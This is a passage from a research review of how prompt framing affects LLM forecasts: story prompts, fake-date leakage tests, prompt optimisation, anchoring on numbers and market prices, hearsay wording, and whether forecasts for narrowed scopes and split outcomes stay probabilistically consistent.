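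An earlier study of the equivalent US survey found that removing personas did reduce accuracy. Its personas were based on real participants' education and employers. These details may have given the model useful information or helped it recall the survey results and economic outcomes from those years. In the second case, the personas would not help predict anything new.

### Forecasts told as stories

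A prompt can also ask for a forecast as part of a story. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events of 2022, after the models' official training cutoff of September 2021. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants entered each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the real winner.

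| Award | Winner | Direct prompt | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from refusals. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to predict in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26%. When it did name one person, it chose Smith about 73% of the time. The story mainly got the model to commit to an answer. The 100 repetitions also cover only five events, so they measure how consistently GPT-4 picked a name and show little about how good its forecasts are in general.

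Pham and Cunningham got mixed results for economic forecasts. When the model wrote a story about an anonymous professor reciting monthly inflation figures, the figures were mostly wrong. When it wrote a speech by Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, the figures were closer to what consumers had expected than to actual inflation. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the prompt made the speech's figures lower and less accurate.

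Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, repeated the comparison on 334 Metaculus questions, with 12 models and the same news summaries in both prompts. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the narrative prompt. OpenAI's o3 went from a Brier score of 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-V3 from 0.180 to 0.269. Across the 12 models, the score worsened by an average of 0.040, as much as the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters. On a second set of 130 questions, with news Lu had collected on the day each question opened, ten of the 12 did worse. The exceptions on both sets were Qwen3 models, whose differences were mostly small.

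This is strong evidence against the story as a general technique, although the two prompts differed in more than their setting. The direct prompt told the model to weigh factors for and against and to give a range before its final number. The narrative prompt replaced those steps with dialogue and said the two experts were never wrong, to stop the model from writing scenes in which they regret a bad forecast. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the missing steps. The models in Lu's test also rarely refused, so the story could not help by avoiding refusals, as it had with GPT-4.

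### False dates and remembered outcomes

GPT-4 may have seen the 2022 Oscar results in its training data. It chose Kotsur 100 times out of 100, even though the film awards that usually foreshadow the Oscars took place in early 2022, after that data supposedly ended. It could also have consistently favoured him without having seen the result. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaks by asking about other 2022 events, such as basketball results and lottery numbers, and the models failed to answer correctly. These checks don't rule out a leak of Oscar news.

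Researchers who test models on past events often tell them to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to check whether this works. One of their prompts tells the model not to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002, except the statistics provided. It then gives today's date as May 15, 2005, along with the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt is identical except that today's date is February 15, 2030 and the other dates are shifted to match. A model that obeys the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

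The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt, on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed it for interest rates, inflation and growth, and the gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models made lower forecasts under the real date than under the false one, usually because they read the numbers as the start of a recession. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the stress in the financial system, although its instructions excluded anything after November 2005. DeepSeek-V3.1 often reached the lower forecast without mentioning any real events, so reading a model's explanation is not enough to detect remembered outcomes.

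A model could also fail this test if the date affected its forecasts for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the date within the years up to 2035, where the models have nothing to remember. The forecasts shifted somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but in most cases the shifts were much smaller than those between the real and false dates. Another problem is that the prompt also forbids knowledge of events before the forecast date. A forecaster in November 2008 could legitimately know that banks were failing. In a second version, the ban started on the forecast date itself, and Qwen3's explanation for August 2008 referred to the fall in oil prices later that year.

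The failures cast doubt on any prompt comparison that relies on events from the training period, because an instruction that helps a model recall outcomes will look like one that helps it forecast. In Iadisernia and Camassa's experiment, this risk affects the 44 of 50 survey rounds that predate 2024, but not the later six. Schoenegger et al. and Lu avoided it by using questions that resolved after the models' training data ended.

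### Searching for a better prompt by machine

Researchers who cannot guess the best instructions can have a program test many. Wilson published the results of one such search at Metaculus in June 2025. The program scored candidate prompts on 112 training questions, and Wilson then compared the best two with Metaculus' standard prompt on 230 new test questions. Many questions had not yet resolved, so each forecast received the score it would earn on average if the Metaculus community's probability were the true one. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0, and copying the community would have scored 38.8 on the test questions.

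| Model used in the search and the test | Standard prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The prompts that worked best for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on having the model criticize and defend its own forecast. They also beat the standard prompt on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, two other OpenAI models, but did worse on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The weakest model gained most. The 90% intervals extend about 4 to 8 points either way, so only the second prompt's gain for GPT-4.1-nano is clear.

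The results on live questions were less favourable. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question with its optimised prompt in the fall 2025 tournament, against 4.71 with the standard prompt, over about 350 questions. The prompt search may have favoured instructions that led the model to imitate the community's forecasts, which are sometimes out of date. In spring 2026 the optimised version came seventh among Metaculus' 65 in-house bots, ahead of newer models such as Grok 4. Its average was 6.84 points, but the interval of 3.10 to 10.57 covers the averages of every bot from second to twelfth place, so the ranking is weak evidence that the optimised prompt helped.

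### Is there less to gain with newer models?

Current bots get much of their advantage from scaffolding, the software around the model that searches for news, calls the model several times and combines the answers. In fall 2025 the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of model progress. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's in-house bots reached the top ten.

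Little of that advantage can be credited to better instructions. Prize winners in fall 2025 averaged about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the others, and 86% of them combined several forecasts. Metaculus surveyed bot makers about the spring 2026 tournament and compared methods with scores for 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions. Using explicit base rates had correlated with higher scores among the fall winners (0.38), but showed almost no correlation in the spring (0.02). Self-criticism (−0.07) and scenario analysis (−0.10) had slightly negative correlations. The highest correlations were for using GPT-5.4 as the final model (0.42), checking similar questions or markets (0.34) and scraping web pages (0.33). None of the 33 features was statistically significant after correction, and better-funded teams may do more of everything.

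Instructions might matter less now because reasoning models already work through a question before answering, so telling them to think step by step adds little. DeepSeek-R1 fits this explanation, since it did not gain from the prompt search, but o1 and o1-mini responded to prompts much as the older models did. The controlled comparisons of instructions also tested only models released by mid-2025. The evidence that instructions can harm forecasts is more consistent than the evidence that they help. Prompts built around Bayesian updating did badly in both rounds of Metaculus' search, as they had for Schoenegger and colleagues, so a bot maker who adds such a procedure should first compare it with the question alone on events that are not in the model's training data.

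## How strongly do numbers and reports in the prompt pull the forecast?

Forecasting prompts usually supply background material, much of it numbers such as last quarter's sales, opinion poll results or prediction market prices. A number may move the forecast because it is informative about the outcome. It may also pull the forecast towards itself merely by being in the prompt, which psychologists call anchoring. Only the pull of an uninformative number is a framing effect, so researchers who study anchoring mostly use arbitrary numbers.

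### Measuring the pull

The usual test asks the same question once with a high anchor and once with a low one. The anchoring index is the gap between the two estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. For quantities that a forecaster can miss by a large factor, it is better to take logarithms first:

index = (ln E_high − ln E_low) / (ln A_high − ln A_low)

E stands for the estimates and A for the anchors. Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 66.7 (100 multiplied and divided by 1.5). A model estimates 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one. The estimates differ by ln(110/95) = 0.147 and the anchors by ln(150/66.7) = 0.811, so the index is 0.147/0.811, or about 0.18. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors.

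Probabilities have a fixed scale, so for most forecasts the index can be the difference between two forecasts divided by the difference between the numbers in their prompts, both in percentage points. At an index of 0.18, prompts that mention 60% and 20% would produce forecasts about seven points apart.

The index is noisy when it is computed from few answers. If a model's single estimates vary by about 10% from run to run, the index from one pair of estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.17, nearly as large as the index in the example. Noise can push the index below 0 or above 1. The index doesn't measure accuracy, because the number that pulls the forecast may be right or wrong.

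### Slot machines and comparison questions

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first makes a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2500 fjords, and then gives the number. The other 40 have an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times for most models. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the two anchors led to significantly different answers and the index exceeded 0.4. They counted a question with an irrelevant sentence as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

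| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Larger models anchored less, especially on the slot-machine questions. The comparison questions are a weaker test of irrational behaviour, because someone who asks whether there are more than 2500 fjords may have a reason for picking 2500, so a model that doesn't know the answer could reasonably treat the number as a hint. Some comparison questions, such as those about preferences or bargaining, also have no factual answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang,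 2026) reused the set but dropped 24 of the 60 comparison questions, 19 of them for this reason.

The scoring probably overstates the effect too. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, so a model that moved away from the anchor raised the average as much as one that moved towards it. The 20% threshold for slot-machine questions is based on pairs of single answers, so sampling noise makes a question more likely to reach it.

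The two reasoning models had the lowest totals, but they were only slightly ahead of GPT-4o, with 19 and 20 anchored comparison questions against its 22. Qwen3 had only 30 runs per question instead of 100, which makes it harder for any difference to reach significance. The study also didn't test the same model with and without reasoning, so the small advantage may come from better models in general. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it wasn't anchored. That fits the researchers' idea that reasoning dilutes the anchor with other considerations, but a model that ignored the anchor for any other reason would also not mention it. Jhang cites an earlier study in which the stronger GPT models still anchored when prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the number.

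Huang and colleagues' attempts to reduce anchoring in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had uneven results. The models initially anchored on 34.7% and 40.0% of all questions, respectively. Telling them to think carefully raised both figures slightly. Providing background knowledge raised Llama's to 50.5%, and asking for an improved answer in a second turn raised Qwen's to 48.0%. Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations lowered both by one to three points. The best method, having the model set out a standard for judging the question before answering it, cut Llama's share to 24.7% but left Qwen's at 40.8%, because Qwen anchored less on the comparison questions but more on the slot-machine ones.

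*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) avoided sampling noise by computing the probability that a model would write each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, then averaging the answers with those probabilities as weights. The models were told that a spinner had stopped at 10 or 65, asked whether the share of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the share. Across six small open models and five such questions, the high anchor raised the expected answer by a median of 7.2 points. The anchors were 55 points apart, so the anchoring index is about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the best-known human experiment, which used a different question.

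The study is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. It used only five questions, and its models date from 2019 to 2024 and had little ability to reason. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that the significance tests treat the 101 answer probabilities as independent observations, although they all come from the same model evaluation.

### The same number from a random source and a reliable one

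In autumn 2026, Jhang tested current models to separate the effect of a number from the effect of its stated source. The experiment used 50 factual questions, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. Half of the anchored prompts attributed the number to a random generator, and the other half attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The table gives the log-scale index for prompts that asked for a single estimate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

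| Model | Number from a random generator | Number from a "reliable source" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
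| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The commercial models hardly moved after a number presented as random. This is partly because the questions were easy, since in a pilot these models answered correctly in 70 to 85% of estimates made without an anchor. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved almost halfway towards the same wrong numbers when the prompt attributed them to a "reliable source", so they were not just recalling facts. An index of 0.43 corresponds to estimates of about 119 after a high anchor and 84 after a low one, for a true value of 100. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 8B are too wide to support any conclusion, since a few extreme estimates of an unbounded quantity can dominate the average. Asking for five estimates instead of one moved the index in different directions for different models.

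The pattern was sharper in a second experiment from the same study, which asked models how likely it was that one of two options, such as two software settings, was better for a particular person. Randomly labelling an option as the default or "current choice" shifted the probability by less than two percentage points on average in each of the six models. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances shifted it by 50 to 72 points, depending on which option the adviser favoured.

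An openly random number in the prompt should do little harm to a strong current model's forecasts. The larger risk is a wrong number that appears to come from a reliable source, such as an outdated figure in a news summary. Deferring to the number is reasonable if the source really is reliable, and the index cannot distinguish sensible trust from gullibility.

### Where in the network anchoring arises

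Two studies looked inside small open models using patching, which runs a model on two versions of a prompt and copies internal values from one run into the other. If this reverses the change in the answer, those values were carrying the effect.

Huang and colleagues patched Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions where an anchor had shifted its answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through layers in the first half of the network. Their effect was no stronger than that of the words naming the subject of the question. They concluded that anchoring is shallow.

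*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used 100 questions with nine answer options each, preceded by a sentence about a slot machine that contained a number, the anchor. The control prompt replaced the number with X's of the same length. The paper scored every connection in the network by how much it shifted the model's preference from the correct option towards the anchor. On a scale where 1 means that a small part of the network reproduces the whole effect, sets of connections scored 0.84 to 0.97 and sets of individual components scored 0.36 to 0.71. The anchor therefore seems to act through routes across the network, and there seems to be no single component that could be removed to eliminate the bias.

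These routes were in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B but in the middle and later layers of Qwen2.5 7B, so anchoring is not shallow in every model. Within each model, high and low anchors used almost the same layers. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, kept the layers the same but changed which connections mattered most. A fix made inside one model is therefore unlikely to work in another. The models had to answer with a single letter, and a model that reasons at length before it forecasts might respond to the anchor differently.

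In earlier work, Owusu and colleagues found that confident models resisted anchors even when their answers were wrong, while models with low confidence gave in even when their answers were accurate. Models can't recall the answer to a question about the future, so experiments with factual questions may understate how far an arbitrary number can pull a forecast.

### A market price is an anchor and evidence at once

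A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 45 cents implies a probability of about 45%. The price reflects the judgement of people with money at stake, so a forecaster who ignores it loses useful information. It is hard to decide how far the price should move the forecast.

Some benchmarks deliberately include market prices in the prompt. In Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, every model receives the same news reports and the latest prices and trading volumes. Its first evaluation covered 1,367 events. The benchmark also scores the market price as a competing forecast. Without that comparison, it would be unclear whether a good score came from skill or from copying the price.

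*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of including the market price in the prompt. GPT-5.1 forecast the outcomes of 856 markets on the exchange Kalshi, each on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call, the conference call in which managers discuss the quarter's results. The model forecast seven days before each call, with different material in the prompt.

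| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no added material | 0.2635 |
| GPT-5.1, news | 0.2372 |
| GPT-5.1, transcript of the previous call | 0.2038 |
| GPT-5.1, transcript and news | 0.1991 |
| GPT-5.1, transcript, news and the price as plain text | 0.1674 |
| GPT-5.1, transcript, news and the price as a baseline to test and revise | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% GPT-5.1's revised forecast | 0.1392 |

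With no supporting material, GPT-5.1 did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%, which would score 0.25. News helped a good deal when it was the only material, but very little once the model had the transcript. Adding the market price as one more line of text helped much more. Most surprisingly, telling the model to start from the price, test it against the text and revise it improved the score by a further 0.020, although the evidence in the prompt was the same. This closed three quarters of the remaining gap to the market.

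Even when the prompt included the market price, a transcript and up to 100 news items, GPT-5.1's forecast was still worse than the price alone. The model had read too much into the text. In 70 markets, the price and the model's revised forecast fell on opposite sides of 50%, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. Of these markets, the model was closer in only 1 of the 14 where the price was above 70%. It was closer in 22 of the 38 where the price was between 50% and 70%, which could be luck.

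Mixing the two forecasts limits the damage. Call the weight on the price w, the Brier scores of the price and the model B_m and B_q, and the average squared gap between their forecasts D. The mixture then scores

B = w B_m + (1 − w) B_q − w(1 − w) D.

The last term is always a gain, and it grows with the disagreement between the two forecasts. The published scores imply that D is about 0.0145, so the model's forecast typically differed from the price by about 12 percentage points. On these markets, the best weight on the price is 1/2 + (B_q − B_m)/(2D), or about 0.73, even though the model had already taken the price into account. Kim and colleagues had chosen a similar weight, 0.7, on separate data.

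The resulting gain over the price alone is only 0.001. A rough calculation from the same figures gives a standard error of about the same size, without accounting for the 856 markets coming from only 70 earnings calls. One sentence in the paper gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain five times as large, but the tables give 0.1402. Mixing clearly improved on the model, but it is unclear whether it improved on the market.

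### How much forecasters add to the price on ForecastBench

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round are market questions, which come with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's public files and scoring code to calculate what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged.

ForecastBench adjusts each forecaster's Brier score by subtracting the score of the market price on the due date and adding back that price's average score across all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. It then converts the result, B, to an index, 100 × (1 − √B). On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, and the due-date price scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score was 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6, the same as on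 the published leaderboard. Copying the price in the prompt would have scored 70.9, which is 4.7 points below the superforecasters and 5.7 points below Cassi AI's system.

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the market price. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 such runs. The median model scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that always answering 50% would score. As in the earnings-call markets, the models improved a great deal by moving towards the price but still scored worse than the price itself.

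AI and superforecasters perform about equally well on market questions, but both could see the market price, and the superforecasters' written reasons refer to it. Their parity on these questions therefore means that they add about equally to the price, which was already a good forecast. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have.

Dominus also makes the stronger claim that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown and none did demonstrably better. The statistical test behind this claim instead compares forecasters with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). A forecaster who copied the prompt's price exactly would therefore tend to lose. The test still has some value because forecasters with web access could have looked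 up a newer price, but the count of 204 out of 273 is the fairer comparison for a forecaster who relied on the prompt.

A forecast close to the market price in the prompt doesn't prove that the model copied it. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster would land near the market. A better test would be to raise the price in the prompt by 20 points, leave everything else the same, and use the change in the forecast to measure how much weight the model gave to the number itself. Neither the earnings-call study nor ForecastBench's paired runs included this test.

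### "You learned" and "someone said"

Models usually adjust their forecasts less when the prompt presents new information as hearsay. *Hearsay or Fact?* introduced each added sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the "learned" wording, forecasts moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. With the "someone said" wording, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of 15 model configurations. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the difference was 0.9 points, and the small Qwen3.5 4B, where the "someone said" wording moved forecasts slightly more.

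The models did not discount hearsay evenly. The table gives the average change in probability, in points.

| Model | Opposing sentence, learned | Opposing sentence, someone said | Supporting sentence, learned | Supporting sentence, someone said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −26.4 | −19.6 | +26.9 | +25.5 |
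| OLMo-2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |

Hearsay in favour of a statement moved the three commercial models only 5 to 10% less than the same evidence stated plainly, while hearsay against it moved them a quarter to a third less. OLMo-2, a small open model, discounted hearsay in favour more than hearsay against. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating. If the commercial models' pattern holds for forecasts, a news summary full of anonymous reports would leave them with a higher probability than the same facts stated plainly, even if the reports for and against were equally strong.

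Hearsay also raised the share of sentences that moved the probability the wrong way, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. The study treats this as a change in the direction of the movement, not just a reduction in its size. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation, because the probabilities before and after the added sentence came from separate runs, and noise reverses the sign more often when the real movement is smaller. The study has no human ratings of how far each sentence ought to move the probability, so it cannot show which wording led to the better judgement.

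This choice of wording matters to anyone who has a program summarise the news before a model forecasts. "Two newspapers report that OpenAI has hired banks" and "OpenAI has hired banks" may describe the same article, but a summary that drops the attribution presents a report as fact. On these results, that could shift the forecast by several points, and by more when the news counts against the event than when it supports it.

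## Does the forecast respond properly when the scope is narrowed or the outcomes are split?

Paraphrasing a question or adding an irrelevant number should not change a forecast, but changing the question's scope usually should, because a shorter deadline or a higher threshold makes the question about a smaller event. Probability theory determines the direction of the change and sometimes its size, so a model can fail by moving its forecast the wrong way or too little.

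### Smaller events and complete sets of outcomes

A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. This rule applies to thresholds and places as well as to deadlines like OpenAI's in March and June. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election example. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%, so a forecaster who gives 50% to the first and 40% to the second must have at least one of them wrong.

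Whether a later date should raise or lower a forecast depends on the question. OpenAI is less likely to stay private until June 15 than until March 15, so the later date should lower that forecast. No such rule applies to questions about a single day, such as whether a share price will be above $100 on June 15, because the price can rise and fall back.

The other rule is that when outcomes exclude each other and cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 1. If a forecaster gives 15% to a filing before March 15, 25% to one between then and June 15, and 60% to a later filing or none, a filing before June 15 must get 40%.

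### How far should a shorter deadline lower the forecast?

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of going bankrupt within 12 months. The ordering rule allows any figure from 0 to 40% for the first three months, so a more precise answer needs an assumption about timing. The simplest is a constant hazard rate, which means that a company that has survived so far faces the same risk in every coming month. If P is the probability over T months, the probability over t months is

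p(t) = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T).

Here that gives 1 − 0.6^(3/12), or 12%. Dividing 40% by four gives 10%, which is slightly too low, because the company can fail in a later quarter only if it has survived the earlier ones. The table shows the results for the same 40% under other assumptions.

| How the risk is spread | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 12% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
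| Half of such companies have an 80% risk per year, half have none | 17% | 28% | 40% | 48% |
| No risk for six months, then a constant rate | 0% | 0% | 40% | 78% |

The second row describes a forecaster who doesn't know how financially weak the company is. This uncertainty always pushes the three-month figure above 12%, because each quiet month is evidence that the company is one of the safe ones. The third row suits events that need preparation, such as laws and mergers. The formula also fails for scheduled events. If the company's only danger is a loan repayment in May, nearly all of the risk falls in that month.

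*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the third pattern in questions about institutions that had announced a plan. Questions on whether the plan would happen within the next three months almost always resolved No, because large institutions work on longer timetables.

Their company, FutureSearch, uses a prompt that makes the model compare deadlines before it answers. For a question about bankruptcy in the next three months, the prompt suggests also forecasting the next one, two and five years. In its example, a forecaster at 40% for 12 months might give 10% for three months, or 25% if the danger is greater in the near term. The first pair implies a risk of about 3.5% a month for the first three months and 4.4% a month after that, and the second about 9% and 2.4%. Both can be reasonable. The prompt makes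 the model estimate how the risk changes over time, but that estimate can still be wrong.

Nobody has published a test of this step on its own. Bosse and colleagues used the prompt with five combinations of research and forecasting models on 1,499 questions, most of them about events between mid-October and the end of 2025. The average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so the models still gave too much probability to events in a short window. The study didn't include a run without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction helped.

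### Scope insensitivity, unpacking and partition dependence

Scope insensitivity is a tendency to change a judgement too little when the size of the thing being judged changes. Forecasts can show it even when they obey the ordering rule. For example, giving a company a 40% chance of failing within 12 months and a 38% chance of failing within three months implies that, if it survives the first three months, it has only a 3% chance of failing in the next nine.

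Unpacking means describing an event as a list of its parts, which often raises its judged probability. "Will the listing be delayed?" might get a lower number than "Will a lawsuit, a market fall, a regulator or anything else delay the listing?", although the two questions cover the same events. Partition dependence means that an outcome's judged probability changes with how the options are divided. For example, "this year" should get the same probability whether "next year" and "later" are separate options or merged into one.

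The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such effects with support theory in 1994. In their account, people attach a degree of support to a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can have different support. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)), where s is the support. Unpacking a description into specific possibilities adds support, because it brings to mind some that a general phrase leaves vague. Suppose X, Y and Z are the only possible outcomes and each has a support of 1, while "not X" has a support of 1.5, less than the 2 that Y and Z have when listed. X then gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. If the same holds for Y and Z, the three probabilities add up to 120%. The probabilities of an event and its negation still add up to 100%, because both are calculated from the same two support values.

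Costello and Watts (2012) propose in *Surprisingly Rational* that random error is enough to explain the pattern. In their model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and they misread each case with a small probability d. The average estimate for an event with true probability P is then P + d − 2dP, which is closer to 50% than P is. The average estimates for n exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 1 + (n − 2)d, which is 1 for an event and its negation and grows with each additional outcome.

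Both accounts therefore predict that the probabilities of three or more outcomes will sum to more than 1. They differ on the effect of wording, since support theory predicts a higher probability for "Y or Z" than for "not X", while the noise model predicts the same probability for both.

### Tests on classification and images

*Beyond Calibration*, the September 2026 audit of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, tested both predictions on 160 short texts. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text. For example, a passage could support a conclusion, contradict it or leave it open. The researchers asked about each label in a separate question.

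| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B (first answer token) |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Texts where the total was on that side of 1 | 159 of 160 | 132 of 160 |
| "Y or Z" compared with "not X" | 5.0 points lower | 6.3 points lower |
| Narrower statement rated more than 5 points above a broader one | 8.4% of checks | 14.5% of checks |

Jev's total of 1.14 is consistent with both support theory and the noise model, but neither fits the other results. Unpacking the complement into "Y or Z" lowered its probability in both systems, whereas support theory predicts an increase. With the error rate d set to 0.14 to match Jev's total, the noise model predicts an average of 62% for both "Y or Z" and "not X". Jev gave 62.4% for "Y or Z" and 67.4% for "not X". To produce Qwen's total of 0.71, the noise model would need a negative error rate, which is impossible.

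Part of Qwen's shortfall came from how the experimenters read its answers. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, the average for a single label was about 34%, which implies a total of about 1.03 across the three labels. Asking one question that lists all three labels makes the probabilities add up to 1, but those probabilities differed from the separate answers by 9 points for Jev and 13 for Qwen. A user who needs probabilities for every outcome should therefore not mix the two kinds of question.

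The way the options are divided matters too. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) studies models that take an image and return one probability for each listed answer. In one case, a model asked where a guitar was relative to a dog gave 98% to "upper left", the correct answer. When the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the merged option got 31% and the model chose "center".

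Across 3,427 cases where options were merged into one, such as "A or B", the smallest model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 points less than the total for its parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most likely part alone. The average shortfall was still 5.4 points for the largest model, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The smallest model seems to have treated "A or B" as something halfway between A and B, since the average of the parts predicted the merged option's strength better than their sum did. Training it on the correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% but didn't reduce the shortfall, which was 12.3 points afterward.

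In both studies the text or image contains the answer, so the results may not carry over to forecasts. They suggest that these systems' probabilities don't always add up to more than 1, and that adding "or" can lower a probability it should raise.

### Tests on forecasting questions

The largest test on real forecasts comes from Yuan and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Another model wrote logically related versions of each question, including its negation, a "ladder" of increasingly broad events and, for 369 questions, the remaining outcomes of a complete set. The researchers checked 150 of these groups of related questions by hand and found no mistakes. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately.

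The table converts the published squared errors into root mean square errors, which show the typical miss but give large misses extra weight. For ladders, it gives the average amount by which the forecast for a narrower event exceeded the forecast for the next broader one, counting correct orderings as zero.

| Rule | Market questions | Database questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation add up to 1 | 28 points | 13 points |
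| Complete set of outcomes adds up to 1 | 35 points | 57 points |
| Broader events are at least as likely | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |

Sampling noise can't explain the misses in the first two rows. If single answers vary by about 4 points, as Cao and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4, the total for four outcomes should differ from 100% by about 8 points. Noise could explain much of the third row, because it would put two equally likely events in the wrong order by 2.3 points on average.

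Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 supports the same conclusion. It cut the ordering errors by 53%, compared with about 68% if they were pure noise. It cut the combined errors for negations and complete sets by only 42%, compared with 90% if they were pure noise. GPT-5.1 seems to put nested events in roughly the right order but to estimate the probability of each outcome in a complete set without regard to the others. The combined errors are squared, so they don't show whether its totals were usually above or below 1.

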